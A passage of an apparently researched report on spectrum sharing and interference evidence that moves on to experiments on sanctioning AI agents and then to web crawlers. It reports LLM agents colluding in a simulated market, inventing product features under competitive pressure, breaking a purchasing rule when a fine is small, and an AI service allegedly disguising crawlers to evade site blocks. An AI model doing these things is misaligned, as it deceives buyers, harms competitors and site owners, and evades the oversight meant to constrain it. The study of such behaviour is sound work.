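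NCTA (2023), the cable industry's association, summarised NTIA's first analysis in comments to the agency. The share of US counties with at least one active station rose from 56% to 78% in 21 months, and more than 70% of stations were in rural areas. Four out of five of all active stations used only the bottom tier.

Mobile carriers doubt that these numbers show much new service. Their association, CTIA, argued that perhaps half the stations could be older equipment belonging to rural internet providers, which used part of the band before the sharing system existed. CTIA opposes extending the model to other bands, so it has an interest in this argument. But the objection is reasonable, because a device count doesn't separate new networks from re-registered ones.

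A count also doesn't measure how heavily anyone uses the band. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026*, a summary of a panel discussion, the SAS administrators hold unpublished coverage data. Two panellists wanted measurements of which frequencies are occupied, where and when.

### Who says there has been no interference

NCTA told NTIA in May 2023 that there had been "no reported instance of harmful interference" to protected incumbents in the band, and cited a 2022 report by an FCC advisory council. NCTA's members include Charter, Comcast and Cox, three of the five biggest winners in the auction of priority licences. On the 2026 panel, NCTA's Mary Claire York made the stronger claim that users had shared with the Navy "with no interference instances".

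Federated Wireless has made a similar claim about its own system, announcing zero interference from the start of 2024 through March 2025 (Fierce Network, *Federated Wireless CEO*). Federated sells SAS services and expected to hold about 70% of that market by June 2025, so a confirmed case of interference would damage its business.

The broadest support comes from an advisory committee to NTIA, which consulted people in industry, government and universities. According to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Advisory Committee Endorses Improvements to Citizens Broadband Radio Service*, those consulted "unanimously felt" that commercial use had not caused harmful interference to vital federal systems. But the committee also recommended creating a process for accepting complaints and making improvements, because none had been defined. The unanimous opinion is useful evidence, but it would be more persuasive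 if someone had been collecting complaints.

Federal officials have been less specific. In an NTIA (2024) announcement, the agency's head called the arrangement a "win-win" and the Navy's chief information officer spoke of balancing economic and defence priorities, but neither said whether any radar had suffered interference.

How much the lack of reports proves depends on how often incumbents notice and report interference. If they report half of all incidents, five incidents would produce at least one report 97% of the time, so having no reports would be strong evidence of fewer than five incidents. If they report only one incident in twenty, even 13 incidents would more likely than not produce no reports. A radar crew may see only a slightly noisier display and never suspect a commercial network. The Navy might also keep a problem private if a complaint would reveal where a ship had been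 or how well its radar worked.

Commercial users can experience interference that a database operator never hears about. Federated's chief executive, Iyad Tarazi, told Fierce Network that the company had received no interference reports from commercial users in 18 months. At a conference that week, the head of Moso Networks, which builds private networks, said large outdoor cells were interfering with companies' own networks. An engineer from another firm described difficulties using the bottom tier outdoors where there are many stations. Federated replied that it had no record of those deployments or any problems with them. The networks may have used a different SAS, or their owners may never have complained to Federated.

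Those networks may not have broken any rules, because bottom-tier users have no right to protection from one another. A database can therefore protect the Navy while service for these users gets worse.

### The smaller Navy protection areas

A change made in 2024 is the clearest evidence that protecting incumbents restricted other users. When radar becomes active, a SAS may have to suspend or move any base station in a surrounding neighbourhood that could contribute to interference. In June 2024 NTIA, after working with the Navy, asked the FCC to let SASs calculate those neighbourhoods with a less cautious model.

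New America's *CBRS 2.0 FAQ* describes three changes to the model. The model now accounts for buildings and foliage that weaken signals, and it uses less conservative assumptions about how signal losses vary over time. It also uses a station's typical power output, taking into account how much of the time it transmits, instead of constant maximum power.

NTIA estimated that the smaller neighbourhoods would give about 72 million more people uninterrupted access to service in the band, bringing the total to roughly 240 million. Texas gained the most, at 9.3 million. Landlocked Arizona and Oklahoma gained 4.5 million and 3.6 million, because the neighbourhoods also surround inland military sites. The OnGo Alliance, an industry group, calculated that 97% of US land would lie outside the areas where federal activity can interrupt service, up from 78%, according to Communications Daily's *CBRS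 2.0 Seen as Laying Path for Further Changes to 3.5 GHz* (2024).

No radar moved to make this possible. If the new model is right, the old one exposed 72 million people to interruptions that were not needed to protect the radars. The radars now receive more interference than the limit allows if the new model is too optimistic. The Navy's agreement is some evidence that the model is right, since the Navy would suffer if it were wrong. NCTA had also argued in 2023 that the old calculations were too conservative because they ignored obstacles. If NCTA was right, the band's clean record up to that point is unsurprising, but it is little evidence of how well the system works with thinner margins.

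The change also lets stations outside the neighbourhoods operate for up to 24 hours without renewing their authorisation. This keeps them running if they lose contact with a SAS, but it slows down any order to shut off a faulty station. That delay is less risky there than near the coast, where a ship may need the band cleared within minutes.

The FCC endorsed the new model the day after NTIA's request, provided that each SAS administrator first showed its system could apply the model. New America expected the changes to take effect by the end of that summer, and the Technology Policy Institute lists them among the upgrades of 2023–2024.

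A broader revision has gone more slowly. The FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024) reviewed how the band protects federal users and proposed further rule changes. The comment period closed in November 2024. The proposal was still pending in May 2026 amid the dispute over power limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026). Arpan Sura of the FCC told the 2026 panel that the agency had "more immediate goals on the horizon".

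Auction prices also suggest that the sharing rules reduced what bidders would pay. Priority licences at 3.5 GHz sold for 22 cents per megahertz per person covered, while licences in the neighbouring 3.45 GHz band sold for 73 to 74 cents. Paroma Sanyal, an economist on the panel, attributed the gap more to uncertainty about the interference rules and about how the two commercial tiers would interact than to sharing itself. Sanyal also argued that auction revenue understates the value of the band's many small networks.

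### When a storm blinds the sensors

A SAS must treat an area as occupied by radar if the area's sensors lose power or their data connection. A storm that cuts power to a sensor can therefore stop base stations elsewhere on the coast from transmitting, even if they still have power.

In January 2026, two days before Winter Storm Fern was due, Federated Wireless, which operates both sensors and a SAS, asked the FCC to waive this rule. According to the FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver of Citizens Broadband Radio* (2026), the company warned that outages could affect about 25,000 base stations and disconnect millions of customers. The FCC let it treat areas whose sensors were cut off as free of radar until the sensors were reconnected.

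The FCC attached five conditions:

- The waiver applied only while a power or data outage prevented a sensor from communicating with Federated's SAS.
- It ended when service returned or on February 5, whichever came first.
- Federated had to confirm to the FCC, the Department of War and the Navy within three business days that power and data service had returned.
- Any request for an extension had to arrive at least three business days before the waiver expired, and show what Federated had done to restore the sensors and what remained to be done.
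- Federated had to clear an area immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the Department of War told it to.

The FCC issued orders with the same title and conditions, but new expiry dates, for three later storms: in April for Typhoon Sinlaku in Guam, in July for Tropical Storm Bertha on the Gulf coast, and in September for Hurricane Lowell in Hawaii.

| Storm | Base stations at risk | Request filed | Storm expected | Waiver granted |
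|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | 25,000 | January 21 | January 23 | January 23 |
| Sinlaku | 2,000 | April 13 | April 14 | April 15 |
| Bertha | 60,000 | July 21 | July 21 | July 23 |
| Lowell | 500 | September 4 | September 7 | September 4 |

The Bertha waiver came two days after the storm's expected landfall. If sensors had lost power that first night, the rule would have required Federated to clear the band when residents most needed to call for help. The FCC said each of the four storms created "unique circumstances", but by September 2026 it had issued at least 19 such orders in four years. A standing rule for outages, with the same conditions, would remove the wait for a waiver.

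Engineers say that a system "fails safe" if a fault leaves it in the state that does least damage. Which state that is depends on whose damage counts. Clearing the band protects a radar that may not be there, while leaving it open protects customers who certainly are. When a sensor goes blind, clearing the area is the better choice if:

chance radar is present × harm from interfering with it > chance it is absent × value of the service lost

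If radar is present 5% of the time, clearing the band is worthwhile only if an hour of interference does more than 19 times as much damage as an hour of lost service. That may be true on an ordinary day, especially if the radar is guarding a ship against attack. Lost service does more damage during a storm, so clearing the band then may do more harm than good.

A SAS administrator cannot estimate the first probability well, partly because the rules forbid a SAS from storing information about ships' movements. The military can estimate it, so the last of the five conditions is the most important. That condition allows service by default and gives the incumbent a veto, much like the emergency beacon that Woyach proposed for services that rarely transmit.

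The veto has a gap because the conditions require Federated to report when a sensor's power and data service return, but not when the sensor fails. A ship's crew could therefore believe that the sensors were protecting its radar when they were not. The conditions also do not require backup batteries or a second data connection, either of which would reduce the need for waivers.

These waivers complicate Federated's claim of zero interference. The company obtained at least five in 2024, a year the claim covers. Whenever it used one, it had no sensor reading to show whether radar was present, so it could not have known from its own data that no interference occurred.

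### Testing and complaints at 6 GHz

In February 2024 the FCC approved seven automated frequency coordination (AFC) systems to control standard-power devices at 6 GHz. Communications Daily's *In Win for Wi-Fi Industry, FCC Approves Launch of 6 GHz AFCs* reports that the systems had gone through laboratory tests and a public trial. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for electric utilities, raised many objections to the trial results. AT&T disputed some data points, and the AFC operators resolved most of its concerns.

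The FCC concluded that the AFC systems followed its rules. That established that they calculate exclusion zones correctly, but not that the zones are large enough. AT&T wanted the systems' operators to work with other industries on how to do the calculations. The Enterprise Wireless Alliance supported the idea, hoping that common methods would ensure that different systems produced consistent results.

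As a condition of approval, the FCC required the seven AFC operators to set up a joint process by April 23, 2024, for receiving and resolving complaints of possible interference. A microwave operator that suspects interference from a Wi-Fi device can therefore report it, and the AFC operators can check which registered access points were nearby and what frequencies they were using. But low-power indoor routers are not registered, so if one caused the interference, the check would not find it, and the complaint might look unfounded.

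The FCC has since let AFC systems calculate interference less cautiously. In December 2024 it allowed five of them to assume that a building's walls weaken the signal by up to 6 decibels, or a factor of four, if the access point's certification restricts it to indoor use. The FCC's *Comsearch and C3Spectra Request for Waiver of Section 15.407(l)(1)* (2025) extended this to two more. To qualify, an access point cannot be weather-resistant, run on batteries or connect to an external antenna, and it must carry a label restricting it to indoor use. The AFC system must confirm from the FCC's equipment records that the model qualifies.

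The FCC reasoned that these devices would pose no more risk than before because they operate indoors. This is sound for typical buildings, but the signal from an access point beside an open window may lose much less than 6 decibels. The order cites no field measurements and no complaints from the process set up in 2024, so it does not show whether any microwave link has suffered interference since the launch.

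An operator might not recognise such interference anyway. Engineers build microwave links with a reserve of signal strength for bad conditions. Interference can use up part of that reserve without interrupting the link, but the link fails the next time the signal fades. The operator may blame the weather and never file a complaint.

### Measuring harm, reporting and waste

A federal project is collecting some of the missing measurements at 3.5 GHz. A Defense Department spectrum office asked NASCTN, a test network based at the US standards agency NIST, to gather five years of data on whether sharing there works. NASCTN's *DoD CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment (SEA) program* (2022) proposed continuous, automatic measurements of background radio noise, as well as measurements of commercial signals inside always-active protection areas at Army and Marine sites.

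By March 2025, NIST had posted test plans but no findings on its project page, *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (2021). The *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment (SEA) Sensor Data Manual* (Sanders, Romaniello and colleagues, 2026) describes sensors that have since been installed on both coasts and explains how to use their recordings, but it does not assess whether the radars are protected.

To determine whether harm occurred, researchers would need to match such recordings with the SASs' logs of which stations were transmitting. If the noise at a radar's frequency exceeds the limit while nearby stations are on, and drops when a SAS suspends them, those stations are the likely cause. Sensors on land can miss what a ship receives offshore, so some sensors should be on ships. Researchers should also compare noise before and after the protection areas shrank, if anyone recorded the earlier period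 at the same sites.

To measure how often incumbents report harm, a test team could, with the military's consent, transmit weak interference during routine training without telling the radar crews. If crews reported 3 of 20 such tests, the reporting rate would be about 15%, and a year without reports would be poor evidence that no harm had occurred. AFC operators could run the same experiment on microwave links that have a backup.

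Excessive caution is easier to measure than harm, because measuring it does not risk interference. An engineer could compare the total signal that a SAS predicts at a protected receiver with the total that arrives. If the measured total were consistently 10 decibels below the prediction, the real signal would be a tenth as strong as the SAS assumed, and the FCC could shrink the protection area. In *Effect of Federal Incumbent Activity on CBRS Commercial Service*, Souryal and Nguyen study the service that commercial users lose when radar becomes active. They use propagation models based on those in the SASs, so field measurements would also show whether their results need correcting.

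The remaining problem is that areas are sometimes cleared when no radar is there. SAS administrators know how many hours each area was active, and the Navy knows for how many of those hours a ship was using its radar nearby. The Navy could publish a yearly total of those radar hours for each coast without revealing where any ship had been. If the areas were active for 1,000 hours and radar was operating for 600 of them, commercial users lost 400 hours of access unnecessarily.

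## Do sanctions change how AI agents behave?

Researchers can measure the effect of sanctions on AI agents by running the same simulated market with and without them, whereas nobody can rerun the weather-radar band without fines to see how much more interference there would have been. These experiments also test an assumption behind the spectrum jail, that an agent compares the expected penalty with the gain from cheating. A designer can program a radio to make that comparison, but an agent built on a language model responds to a written prompt, and the rest of the prompt may influence it more than the threatened penalty does.

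### A market with a regulator

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models run two competing firms that make the same two products. Each round, both firms decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as they make more of it. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. They can raise their profits by dividing the market, with each firm mostly making a different product.

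The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt, and penalties imposed by a monitoring program. The runs covered six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model paired with itself. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 by measuring how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what competing firms would do.

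| | No rules | Written ban | Monitor with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The ban did not reliably lower the average score, which fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. Penalties lowered the score in all six pairings.

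Every firm starts in the "active" state. The monitor compares public market data with fixed thresholds, looking for signs such as firms changing output in the same direction at the same time or one firm dominating a product. If the data cross a threshold, the firm receives a warning, which costs nothing. If the signs persist, the monitor fines the firm 35% of its profit for the round. The rate rises to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum fine of $200. The last step is suspension, an in-kind sanction that sets the firm's output to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

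A firm can return to the active state from any of these penalties. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return by keeping a clean record, or it can earn a credit by improving for two consecutive rounds and use it to lower its fine by one level. The monitor gives no relief while one firm makes more than about 77% of a product. The scheme resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lived fisheries and irrigation systems.

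The monitor issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Knowing about the penalties was therefore rarely enough for both firms to avoid them. Most of the improvement probably came from firms changing their behavior after the warnings and fines began.

The fines should deter a firm that maximizes expected profit. As a hypothetical example, suppose dividing the market raises the firm's profit from 100 to 130 per round. A fine of 35% of profit takes 45.5, so it cancels the gain of 30 if the monitor imposes it in at least 66% of rounds. The top rate takes the whole 130, so imposing it in about 23% of rounds is enough.

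The results have two weaknesses. The monitor and the collusion score both rely on specialisation and concentration, so firms could have learned to stay below the thresholds while still keeping prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that. The firms in the third condition also received a notice every round describing what the monitor looked for and how to recover from a penalty. The main comparison does not separate the effect of these notices from that of the fines. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would separate them.

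### Regulator, court, peers or mediator

Ng and Shen (2026) adapted this regulator to a marketplace and compared it with seven alternatives in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, barter three goods. Each agent can make only one good and earns points by consuming the other two, so it has to trade. The agent receiving an offer can cheat by taking the goods and delivering nothing. Ng and Shen told each agent in its prompt that its only goal is to maximise its own points.

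The first 50 rounds involve only these agents. Ng and Shen then add programmed cheats in three batches, until 16 of the 34 participants are cheats. The table gives the points earned by the average honest agent.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator carries out the trade if both sides agree to use it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
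| Central regulator: warning, fines of 2 to 6 points, three-round suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a 6-point penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court: 1 point to file, 5-point penalty if guilty | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer punishment: pay 1 point to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

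The regulator made no difference to the total until the cheats arrived. It then kept honest agents' earnings steady, whereas they fell by 11% with communication alone. A useful deterrent would have this effect, but the regulator also fined agents that produced or traded too little, so it may have helped by keeping honest agents producing and trading.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, but a later test gives some idea of how much the totals can vary. When they replaced the programmed cheats with language-model saboteurs, the first version of the saboteurs raised honest agents' total under mediation from 1,556 to 1,773. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs accidentally created more opportunities to trade. Chance could also explain some of the increase, which is almost three times the gap between the regulator and communication alone. The gap between the regulator and peer punishment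 is much larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

Ng and Shen attribute the failure of peer punishment to the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone leaves the punishing to others, but this cannot be the whole explanation. If nobody punished, agents should have earned about as much as they did with communication alone. Instead they earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before there were any programmed cheats to punish. They may have punished one another over ordinary disputes, which destroys 4 points in total for each point spent, or traded less for fear of being punished. Similarly, Ng and Shen say the complaints court's fees discouraged complaints, but an unused court should not have reduced honest agents' earnings by a third.

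The mediator works without punishment. If both agents delegate a trade to it, neither can cheat. The service is free, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades. Like a permission database, it reduces the need to detect offences or trace offenders. But it works only because both sides hand over control of the exchange, which a radio that transmits over an incumbent has not agreed to do.

Ng and Shen then tested the mediator against five more versions of the saboteur prompt. The strongest attack lowered honest agents' total by 13.3%, to 1,350. The saboteurs sent private messages that mentioned a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded honest agents with tempting offers. Ng and Shen did not test the other mechanisms against these attacks, so it is unclear how they would have ranked.

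### Will models pay to punish one another?

Peer punishment depends on whether agents will give up their own resources to punish others and whether they choose the right targets. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents will give up those resources, using groups of seven agents over 15 rounds. Each agent receives 20 tokens per round and chooses how many to put into a common fund. The fund multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each agent does better by keeping its own tokens.

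Agents also choose between two groups. In one, members receive another 20 tokens that they can keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either takes 3 tokens from another member as a punishment or gives them 1 token as a reward. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share who gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
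|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The other models cooperated but almost never punished. Llama's high contributions may have been a response to the threat of punishment, or it may have contributed as much without that threat. The researchers also shuffled the agents' names every round, so a victim could not recognise a cheat in a later round and retaliate.

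Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared a similar game with and without a punishment stage. People's contributions in the final round rise by about 12 tokens out of 20 when they can punish. Contributions from six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens when the game included punishment.

One reason may be that three of the six model sizes punished generous players more than selfish ones. But contributions fell most in a model that punished without regard to generosity, so bad targeting cannot explain everything. Teo also found that the models barely adjusted their play as the game went on, so they may not have learned from penalties either. Without punishment, people contributed less each round, while the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose.

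When Teo's software could not read a punishment decision, it recorded a zero, so the models may have punished more than the figures show. All the models come from one older family and have at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger models might respond differently.

### Agents that write their own rules

In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), agents could propose rules and vote on them every ten turns. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They suggested minimum contributions and a 5% penalty for falling short, but these rules relied on voluntary compliance. This result is limited because only ten of the runs used a contribution game with paid punishment as an option, and all the agents ran on one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

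The researchers compared the agents' rules with rules found by a search program, which tested many candidates in advance. In the contribution game, the program's two main rules were to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend a token to punish anyone who didn't. The program's rules scored 0.470 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and harm. The agents' own rules scored 0.380, and having no rules scored 0.332.

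Niranjani and colleagues then changed the game so that the fund lost a quarter of whatever agents contributed. Cooperation now destroyed value, but agents under the imposed rules kept contributing. They scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for agents that wrote their own rules and 0.513 for agents with no rules. Effective enforcement had become a disadvantage because it kept agents following a rule that no longer suited the conditions.

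In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round to stay in the game. After each harvest, agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. If a majority approves a law, the simulation runs it automatically in every later round. Laws can set catch limits, impose penalties, move savings between agents or exile a member.

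Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, under three levels of supply. The table shows how often the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Exile did not count as starvation.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round (demand is 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

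The improvement when resources were plentiful could still be due to chance. Rehm's test gives a 3.5% probability of a difference at least that large if laws had no effect, but the probability rises to 21% after allowing for the six comparisons in the study.

Under scarcity, the lake cannot feed all five agents, so the group needs savings or fewer members. The agents recognized this and drafted exile laws, but voted most of them down. Across all three fisheries, 16.9% of proposals had a preview that named the agent to be exiled, and only 1.6% of those passed. In a controlled replay of one exile law, agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen later, to an agent not yet named. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate this difference.

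Exile in this game is mainly a way to reduce demand, but agents' votes also depended on procedure. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when voters read that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed. It fell by only 10 points when they read that the removed agent would die.

Giving the community 100 units of savings raised its success rate under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. As in Woyach's queue of radios, rules could not make up for a basic shortage. Letting the models reason at length also raised the rate to 27.5%, but every group that succeeded this way ended with fewer than five members. Reasoning therefore doesn't always make agents worse at managing a common resource, although the results for o1-mini might suggest that it does.

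*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a second fishery experiment that supports that point. Agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and they vote on a shared norm. When fish were plentiful, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept its community alive longer than any of the other six models. In tests with simple programmed agents, cooperation collapsed soon after punishment was switched off. The language-model runs always included punishment, so they cannot show whether it helped.

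### When the agent might not be caught

Detection is much easier in these simulations than in radio because the software records who produced, traded or caught what. This makes attribution automatic, whereas judges struggled to diagnose the failed teams of language models. The monitor in the two-firm market can miss collusion because its thresholds are set cautiously, but it always attributes output to the right firm.

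*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how AI agents behave when they expect to get away with breaking a rule. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation in the prompt required an environmentally certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. One version of the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400.

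| Model | Complied when the prompt gave only the rule | Complied when it added the small fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |

With the fine, five of the twelve models still complied every time, and the other seven complied less often. Breaking the rule saves $2,400, which is also the fine, so it pays unless the agent is certain to be caught. If the audit risk is 10%, the expected fine is only $240. The seven models behaved as the deterrence condition predicts. Without the fine, they had obeyed for some other reason, and the fine gave them a price to compare with the saving. The parents in Woyach's day care example, who pay to collect their children late, made the same comparison.

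The experiment involved a single purchase and no model paid a fine, so it measures the effect of a written threat rather than of punishment. Across all conditions, including pressure from managers and colleagues, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Violations would often be easy to find in a log, because the rule appeared in the models' stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 cases.

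Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, introduced errors into detection. Their agents write product listings for an online marketplace. Under competitive pressure, the agents invented product features at rates of 63–80%, despite instructions to be honest. The marketplace cannot check the claims and sees only complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

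If the marketplace punished every complaint, honest sellers would lose reputation too. Yang and colleagues therefore allow for a normal level of mistaken complaints, and punish only the excess:

penalty = base rate × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − allowance)

A seller faces no penalty if complaints are below the allowance, which was about 7.5%. Above it, a seller with a perfect reputation of 1 faces 4.6 times the penalty of a seller with a reputation of 0, because buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller's claims. The researchers assumed a rate at which buyers' scrutiny declines as reputation rises, so a real marketplace would have to measure it.

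The allowance also lets sellers mislead a few buyers without penalty. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers and 40% of misled buyers complain. An honest seller's complaint rate is 5%, so it pays nothing. But a dishonest seller can mislead about 7% of its buyers before its complaint rate reaches 7.5%.

A lower reputation reduces a seller's sales, but this penalty alone did not reliably make the models honest. The researchers added a short note to the seller's prompt whenever its reputation fell, asking it to reconsider what might have caused the drop. With this note, every model tested invented far fewer features when lying reduced its sales than when lying carried no penalty. Describing the reputation rule in the prompt did not have the same effect. The marketplace can impose the penalty on its own, but adding the note requires the cooperation of the agent's owner.

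Penalties worked across all the models tested in this marketplace and in the two-firm market. In both, the agents suffered repeated losses and received messages about their standing. The models' responses varied much more when Okamoto and colleagues only described a possible fine. This suggests that an agent needs to experience a penalty and connect it with its own conduct for it to work, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

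### Escaping under a new name

In the experiments with lasting penalties, a punished agent could not return under a new name. This matters most for suspensions and reputation. If a firm suspended for five rounds could rejoin as a new firm after one, it would lose one round of profit instead of five and return with no record of earlier fines. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines and debarment into lower scores and restricted access for AI agents, but treats attribution and changeable identities as open problems.

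Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied anonymous agents without sanctions. Three models wrote strategies for groups of up to 256 players, who could see how many others had cooperated but not which ones. The researchers then simulated users copying whichever model and attitude earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and left the group much worse off. Groups like these need sanctions most, but a victim could not tell whom to punish.

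### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the chance of being caught, the rate of wrongful convictions and the cost of a new identity while agents built on different models share one resource. Ng and Shen come closest to comparing the main enforcement methods, but they used accurate records, one model and one run of each method.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game in which ten players each take up to 10 units from a pool of 100. A version with sanctions lets players punish one another. Each unit is worth 1 to the player who takes it but lowers the pool's payout, which all ten share equally, by 3. The taker therefore gains 0.7, and the other nine lose 2.7 between them.

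Suppose an agent gains 0.7 units by taking one unit more than the rule allows. The regulator catches half of those who do this but also punishes 5% of those who comply. A calculating agent should stop cheating once the sanction reaches 0.7 / (0.5 − 0.05), or about 1.6 units. If the regulator catches only 10%, the sanction has to be 14 units. Researchers could run the game with sanctions just above and below these thresholds. If agents calculate, cheating should drop sharply at the threshold. If they think accepting a weak sanction makes cheating acceptable, a sanction below the threshold should produce more cheating than a rule with no sanction. If they learn only from experience, cheating should fall after they have been punished, whatever the prompt tells them in advance.

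The researchers could then let punished agents buy a new name, and repeat the game with a regulator, with peer punishment, and with a program that must approve each withdrawal. Detecting a fall in cheating from 50% to 40% of runs would take nearly 400 runs per condition, more than four times as many as in the two-firm market.

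## Do the lessons carry over to AI agents on the open web?

On the open web, unlike in those experiments, agents from many developers already share a resource that none of them controls. But nobody can rerun the web with different sanctions, and it has no regulator like the FCC. Each site owner decides which programs to admit, often without knowing whose they are.

### What agents share, and the rule they may ignore

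Agents take up a site's server capacity, the number of requests its computers can answer at once. This capacity resembles spectrum because heavy use slows the site for everyone, and the capacity is free again once the requests stop. Agents also use the site's content. Reading an article doesn't use it up, but if the agent's user gets the answer without opening the page, the publisher loses a visit and perhaps advertising income.

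The main rule for crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, is voluntary. A site owner can publish a text file called robots.txt that lists the parts of the site crawlers should leave alone. A crawler can ignore the file, so an owner who wants to enforce it has to block the crawler by refusing its requests. Blocking is an in-kind sanction, since the crawler loses use of the site.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, does much of this blocking. By August 2025, more than 2.5 million sites had used its tools to refuse AI training. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites reports that bots account for about 35% of traffic at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and over half of the traffic Cloudflare measured in 2025. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) puts the automated share of requests at 57.4%. These figures cover all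 bots, including search engine crawlers, so AI's share is smaller.

Bots' share of requests can also understate how much work they create for servers. Servers keep ready-made copies of popular pages but must assemble rarely visited ones, and crawlers tend to fetch both. Suppose a ready-made page takes 1 unit of work to serve and any other page takes 10. If people send 65% of requests, 90% of them for ready-made pages, and bots send 35%, 20% of them for ready-made pages, then bots create about 70% of the work.

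### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI service that answers questions using web pages, of disguising itself to get around blocks. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared programs.

Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought new domain names and set up sites that no search engine had indexed and the public could not discover. The sites' robots.txt files disallowed all bots, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content.

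Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared program, requests arrived from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from outside Perplexity's published address range and switched between addresses and networks. Cloudflare counted 3–6 million of these requests a day, compared with 20–25 million from the declared program. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the disguised traffic. Cloudflare also tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped, and no disguised requests followed.

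Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that its agents are not crawlers, because they fetch a page only when a person asks a question that needs it, and they neither store the page nor train on it. It also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity put its own use of BrowserBase at under 45,000 requests a day. If that is right, it was responsible for at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic.

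### What each side's evidence supports

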